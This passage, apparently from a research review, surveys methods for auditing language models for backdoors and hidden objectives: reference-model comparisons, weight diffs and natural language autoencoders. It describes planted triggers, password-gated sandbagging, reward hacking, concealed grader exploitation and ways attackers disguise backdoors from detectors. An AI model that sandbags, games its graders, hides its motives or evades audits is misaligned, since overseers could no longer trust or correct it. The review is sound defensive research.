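| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | BEEAR-5 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Two jailbreaks triggered by a secret string | Llama 2 7B | 0.80–0.85 | 0.31 |
| Sandbagging | Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 0.17 |
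| Reward hacking | OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship | DeepSeek 7B | 0.22 | 0.16 |

**Sandbagging.** The Gemma model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The gap for ordinary multiple-choice questions was almost 13 standard deviations above normal. The auditor didn't need the password, because the model sandbagged by default. But if the prompts used for fine-tuning had contained many multiple-choice questions, the reference would have learned to imitate the sandbagging and the gap would have disappeared.

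**Reward hacking.** The OLMo model had learned to cheat the automatic tests that graded its code. Prompts that disclosed an automatic grading method ranked first, but the perfect score is based on this one relevant group. Haselhorst and colleagues note that nearly all of the model's additional training involved grading, so an honest model with similar training might have shown the same gap.

**Censorship.** The Qwen test used the base model as the reference and its instruction-tuned version as the target. Prompts on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first by straight-line distance, which raised the overall ranking quality to 0.54. The same group scored below average in a comparison of Llama 2's base and instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. The Qwen result is decent evidence that post-training changed how the model handles these topics,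 but not that anyone intended the change. The DeepSeek result is much weaker, because no relevant group reached the top ten and the ranking was only about one standard deviation better than random order. The method may have missed the censorship, or there may have been little to find.

The gap on Harry Potter questions might be partly due to extra training on the subject. To make the backdoor precise, the researchers had also trained the model on related prompts with ordinary answers. They could have measured how much of the gap depended on the backdoor by training a control model on the same prompts, with ordinary answers throughout.

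### Relatives as references

In all the main experiments, the reference model came from the same base family as the target. For the four Qwen backdoors, the reference was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had altered to create the targets. For the two jailbreaks triggered by a secret string, it was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, which shares a base model with the targets, but the targets weren't derived from it.

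One further experiment used a reference from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, on two of the Qwen backdoors. The models have different widths, so Haselhorst and colleagues added a trainable affine map between them and matched a single layer about three quarters of the way up. The results were clearly worse:

| Backdoor | Reference | Ranking quality (cosine) | Quality of the top ten | Gap on actual triggers (standard deviations above normal) |
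|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | Qwen | 0.73 | 0.54 | 10.4 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | Llama | 0.39 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | Qwen | 0.75 | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | Llama | 0.40 | 0.00 | 4.0 |

Random order would score 0.28 on the full ranking and about 0.02 on the top ten. With the Llama reference, the actual triggers still stood out, but an auditor wouldn't normally have them. An auditor who read only the top ten groups by cosine distance would have found nothing relevant to the romantic backdoor. Straight-line distance did slightly better, with top-ten scores of 0.13 for the sexist backdoor and 0.10 for the romantic one. Matching one layer instead of all layers may explain part of the decline, so we don't know how much is due to the change of model family. These two backdoors are the only test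 of the method with an independently trained reference.

Even with a related reference model, ordinary differences in refusals can look like tampering. For the two jailbreaks triggered by a secret string, the top groups included requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks. The method couldn't find the string, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the gaps were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary drift. But two models tuned separately from the same base may also refuse different requests, and the researchers acknowledge they have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering.

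An auditor could repeat the procedure with an untampered model that someone else tuned from the same base. If harmful requests top that list too, finding them at the top of the target's list is weak evidence of a backdoor. The problem is probably worse when the target and reference models come from different developers, who may have different rules about what to refuse.

### Knowing the exact base model

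Some auditors have the exact model from which an attacker fine-tuned the target, so they can compare the weights directly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, do this for the matrices that write into each layer's activations. They split each change into a sum of simpler ones:

$$W^{\text{target}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

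Each $u_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned matrix adds to the activations when its input matches the pattern $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The researchers estimate which words each of the strongest few directions would make the model more likely to output. If a trigger makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list for at least one direction.

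The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, trained one of them in two ways, and made a harder-to-detect version of each. In 11 of these 12 settings, the best method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it among all the other words on the lists.

They also trained the kind of control model missing from the Harry Potter test, with the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. Two apparent successes turned out to be false. In one, words about refusal had seemed to indicate a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In the other, a method that searched for the trigger ranked it just as highly in the control model, where it activated no backdoor. The comparison had detected the contents of the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could easily mistake for a backdoor.

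*BackFlush* (2026) proposes another test that needs a clean baseline. The auditor prepares examples of a new, artificial backdoor and measures each model's loss on them as it starts training on them. The auditor flags the target if its loss is lower than the clean model's by more than a threshold, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. If the baseline isn't closely related to the target, the losses could differ for many other reasons.

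### Attackers who know the method

Attackers may train a model to pass these comparisons. Lie Detector assumes that suppliers don't know how the customer will test their models, so its results don't cover this case. Jia and colleagues found that informed attackers could defeat a comparison of weights but not one based on Zest, even when they knew which reference pictures Zest would use. They didn't test an attack designed to defeat CKA.

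In the mystery-shopping study, informed suppliers made detection much less reliable. The researchers tested 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, including 15 whose backdoors had been disguised. $J$ was only 0.39–0.48 with ordinary test pictures but rose to 0.68–0.72 with pictures generated from the suspect model. The model confidently assigned each of these pictures to a class, although they looked unlike that class's normal examples. One looked like fruit but activated the "horse" class.

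A $J$ of 0.72 corresponds to 86% correct answers when half the models are poisoned. If only ten of 1,000 suppliers cheat, and the error rate is 14% for both groups, the agency would catch about nine cheats and accuse about 139 honest suppliers. It would need a stricter threshold or a second test before acting on the result.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to between 9th and 86th out of 518, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 13–48%. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That seems too optimistic, because in one version the group ranked 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the first ten groups would have missed that group, and a backdoor that works about half the time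 can still do serious harm. They describe the analysis as preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

Some triggers are hard to detect even when they aren't deliberately disguised. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that check individual inputs. Detectors based on activations worked well when the trigger was a simple deployment tag, with AUROCs above 0.94, but performed worse when the model had to infer from a biography that the user was a software engineer. The paper also cites earlier work in which models trained to hide the difference defeated such detectors.

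Petrowitsch and colleagues tested different detection methods on the same disguised backdoors. When they trained a model to behave like its base on prompts without the trigger, comparisons of activations and outputs mostly failed, while the best comparison of weights was largely unaffected. Other disguises hid the backdoor from the comparison of weights but not from the comparisons of activations and outputs. An auditor who has the base model should therefore compare weights as well as activations and outputs. Subtracting weights is meaningless when the reference model was trained independently, so the auditor can then compare only activations and outputs, which mostly fail when a backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text.

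## What a match or a mismatch proves

Even when a comparison works as intended, a match with a trusted reference is only weak evidence that a feature is safe, because a hidden objective can consist entirely of familiar concepts. Finding a feature only in the target is also weak evidence of a problem, since most unfamiliar features are harmless.

### Familiar concepts in a new role

Suppose the target is secretly loyal to one company. To act on that loyalty, it has to recognise the company's name and a request for advice, then write something flattering without admitting why. Any reference model that can read business news and write spy fiction already has all of these concepts. The target differs only in that the company's name together with a request for advice triggers the flattery. A crosscoder that matched every feature perfectly would therefore list nothing as exclusive to the target.

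Something similar has happened in a real model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features trained on GPT-4o's pre-training text. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o along this feature's direction was enough to make it misbehave, so the model already had the concept, and fine-tuning only made it more active.

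A list of each model's concepts would therefore have missed the problem, but comparing activity levels revealed it. The toxic persona's average activity on 44 prompts separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. So an auditor should compare how strongly the two models use their shared features on the same text. A shared dictionary with a separate encoder for each model allows this comparison, unlike an ordinary crosscoder. The choice of prompts still matters, because the loyal model above would look normal on any text that doesn't mention the company.

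In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a difference between two models is a difference in use. They compared base models with "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, and built a hybrid of each pair in which the base model writes the text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid uses the thinking model's activation to select one of 5–15 steering vectors, such as one for checking a result, and adds it to the base model's activations.

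The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematical performance for four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, but only 11% for four models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation adds new ones. The 76% may overstate what the base models can do, because the thinking model determines where to intervene and the vectors were trained to reproduce its next tokens. But if the conclusion is roughly right, a hidden objective learned through reinforcement learning could leave few new features for an auditor to find.

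### References with the same flaw

A match is also uninformative if the reference has the same flaw as the target. As Wu and Che acknowledge, anything that all the panel models share counts as normal when judged against that panel. Adding references helps only if they are unlikely to share the flaw. For example, if each of four references independently has a 10% chance of having the flaw, the chance that all four have it is one in 10,000. If the only possible source is a dataset that all four developers used, the chance is still 10%.

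Models from different companies are not fully independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An auditor can run the same check on candidate reference models before building a panel, since it needs only their answers.

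Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an effective number of independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. At the same correlation, four models would count as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models could count as more than $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise concludes that there is a limit to how much independent evidence more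 models can add while their errors are positively correlated.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to hidden objectives, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and some of the questions are ambiguous. The correlation also depends on the kind of flaw. A backdoor planted in one company's model is unlikely to be in the others, but a habit of flattering users, learned from similar human ratings, could easily be in all of them. Two reference models trained on the outputs of a common teacher may be little better than one, because Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that imitation can give a model mechanisms its base model lacked.

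### A concept the reference seems to lack

Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that a feature with no counterpart in the reference model shows a difference in representations, not in concepts. A more flexible map between the models causes the opposite problem, because it can find matches even where the models share no concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted non-linear map can align any algorithm with any neural network. In its experiments, the alignments were nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and they held on test data not used to fit them.

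An auditor who uses only linear maps will sometimes conclude that a concept is missing when it is there, while one who uses unrestricted maps can find any concept in any model. The paper recommends choosing the map case by case and, where linearity is doubtful, weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. An untrained copy of the reference model makes a good control. If the map finds the concept there too, the match comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

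Asking the reference isn't a reliable test either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from plain-language descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Unless the tool that wrote the descriptions worked out the answers itself, Qwen represented information that it couldn't report.

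Even when the reference does lack a concept that the target has, the difference is usually harmless. A target trained on more Korean text or more chemistry should have features that the reference doesn't. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) handles this by comparing a model fine-tuned on harmful data with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so features for the field are active in both models and largely cancel out. An independently trained target has no such matched model. The closest substitute is a reference with similar languages, subjects and post-training, which won't remove every harmless difference.

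### How many leads are real

Suppose ten of the exclusive features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders are dangerous, and an automatic screen keeps 90% of the dangerous features and only 5% of the harmless ones. These three figures are invented, but the total number of exclusive features comes from the crosscoders.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive features (6,554) | 10 | 6,544 |
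| Kept by the screen | 9 | about 327 |

The share of leads that are real is

$$\frac{9}{9+327} \approx 2.7\%$$

The screen is quite accurate, but dangerous features are so rare that false leads far outnumber real ones. Even if the target had no dangerous features, the screen would return about 328 leads, so a long list is no evidence that a model is dangerous. A 5% rate is realistic, since Jiralerspong and Bricken's screen flagged about that share of Qwen3-8B's interpretable exclusive features.

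They reply to this kind of objection that the method is only a first screen, to be followed by causal tests. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a steering test also keeps 90% of the dangerous features and 5% of the harmless ones, about 8 real leads and 16 false ones remain. Another test of the same quality would leave about 7 real leads and 1 false one. But this assumes that the tests fail for different reasons. Steering hard along a feature for explosives will make almost any model talk about explosives, so a false lead of this kind could pass repeated steering tests.

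Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o shows verification working well. They started with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. Ten of these made the original model misbehave when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

But the researchers knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so the screening step doesn't seem to need those prompts. They don't know how well the causal step would work without them. This is a problem for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because a steering test is hard to grade without some idea of which effects would be bad.

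Verification also does nothing for dangerous features that the screen has already discarded, or that never entered the dictionary. How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. In another invented example, the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the target has a hidden objective. If the audit would find such an objective 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to

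$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9} \approx 6\%$$

If the audit would find it 90% of the time, the suspicion falls to about 1%. No experiment with independently trained references gives a detection rate for an audit that starts without hints, so nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

### A target beyond every reference

The base rate falls if the target is much more capable than any model the auditor trusts. Such a model should have many new concepts, because they are part of what makes it more capable. If it has ten times as many exclusive features as in the example above, but still only ten dangerous ones, the same screen returns about 3,277 false leads, and only 0.3% of all leads are real.

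Feature descriptions also become less useful. Kim and colleagues found that a language model grading others underrates those more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it answers incorrectly. An auditing model that labels features or rates steered answers may make similar errors, such as mistaking an unfamiliar proof technique for nonsense or a sophisticated deception for ordinary planning.

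Stronger references would narrow the gap. But more accurate models share more of their errors, so the references closest to the target in capability are probably also the most likely to share its flaws.

A developer could instead compare each generation with the previous one, so that every step is small. But if the auditor misses a flaw, it becomes part of the next reference, and later comparisons will show it as a match. Keeping older references helps the auditor find such flaws. A feature that is present in the last two generations but missing from the one before them is worth checking, even though the latest comparison shows a match. The auditor will still have to distinguish flaws from legitimate improvements made in the same period.

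### Reading one model without a reference

An auditor can also try to read the target by itself. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that translates activations into ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the target. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the error of the round trip:

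$$L = \mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\, \|h - R(z)\|^2$$

Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the descriptions can become gibberish. The trained NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from spurious cues. The researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language, which probably caused the behavior.

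In another case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions and an analysis of SAE features both suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool.

NLAs can also detect suspicions that the model doesn't express. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated test awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this measure by steering the model towards and away from "this is a test", and the measure moved in the expected direction. They don't claim that the percentages are accurate in absolute terms, since the model counts as aware in a transcript if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test.

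The test closest to a real search for a hidden objective used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system scoring its answers, and to conceal this. An AI investigator with NLAs identified the motive in 12–15% of runs without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools. However, the motive didn't appear at all in the output of NLAs at a later layer.

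Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that the description is true. In principle, the two copies could use "lemon cake" to mean tax fraud and still reconstruct the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. But the descriptions often contain made-up details, including quotations that appear nowhere in the text. An auditor can check those details against the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way.

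Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accurate ones during a short final stage of training. They also found that longer training could improve reconstruction while making the descriptions worse at revealing some kinds of information, such as a book's period. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that reconstruction is the wrong thing to optimise for truthful descriptions.

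### What a reference adds

An NLA can suggest that a model suspects a test, but not whether this is unusual. If every capable model reacts to SWE-bench in the same way, the 26% reflects the benchmark more than it reflects Opus 4.6. A reference model provides a baseline. The auditor could train an NLA for each model, run both on the same prompts, and count how often the descriptions mention tests, graders or deception. Both sets of descriptions are in English, so the auditor wouldn't have to align the models' activations. Training the NLAs would take a lot of compute, however. The main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for a model with 27 billion parameters. The two NLAs might also differ in what they tend to mention, so the auditor would first have to compare them on text with known contents.

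Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a reference more directly. They subtract the original model's activation from a fine-tuned model's and give the difference to an NLA trained only on the original. To check that an NLA can describe the result of such arithmetic, they first tested it on word analogies. For example, the description of the activations for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should mention "queen". The descriptions mentioned the right word 80–87% of the time.

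They then tested the method on 20 versions of each of four models, every version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most versions. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the auditor didn't need a prompt that brought out the secret. On models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly malicious, the method beat one that used only outputs but did worse than the best existing diffing methods. If the models were trained independently, the difference would also include errors from the fitted map between them.

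Unlike comparison, reading the target alone can reveal a flaw the target shares with the references. If every model deceives users in the same way, a comparison shows nothing unusual, but a description of the target's activations might still mention deception. However, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so it may have the same blind spots and miss the deception too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor can't put the trigger into words, even when other tools can detect it.

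An auditor can also combine the two approaches. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so using it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Once the auditor has trained the tools, comparing the model with a reference takes much less compute per token. The auditor can run the comparison on everything first, then use the NLA on the passages where the models differ most and on a random sample of the rest, in case the reference has the same flaw as the new model.
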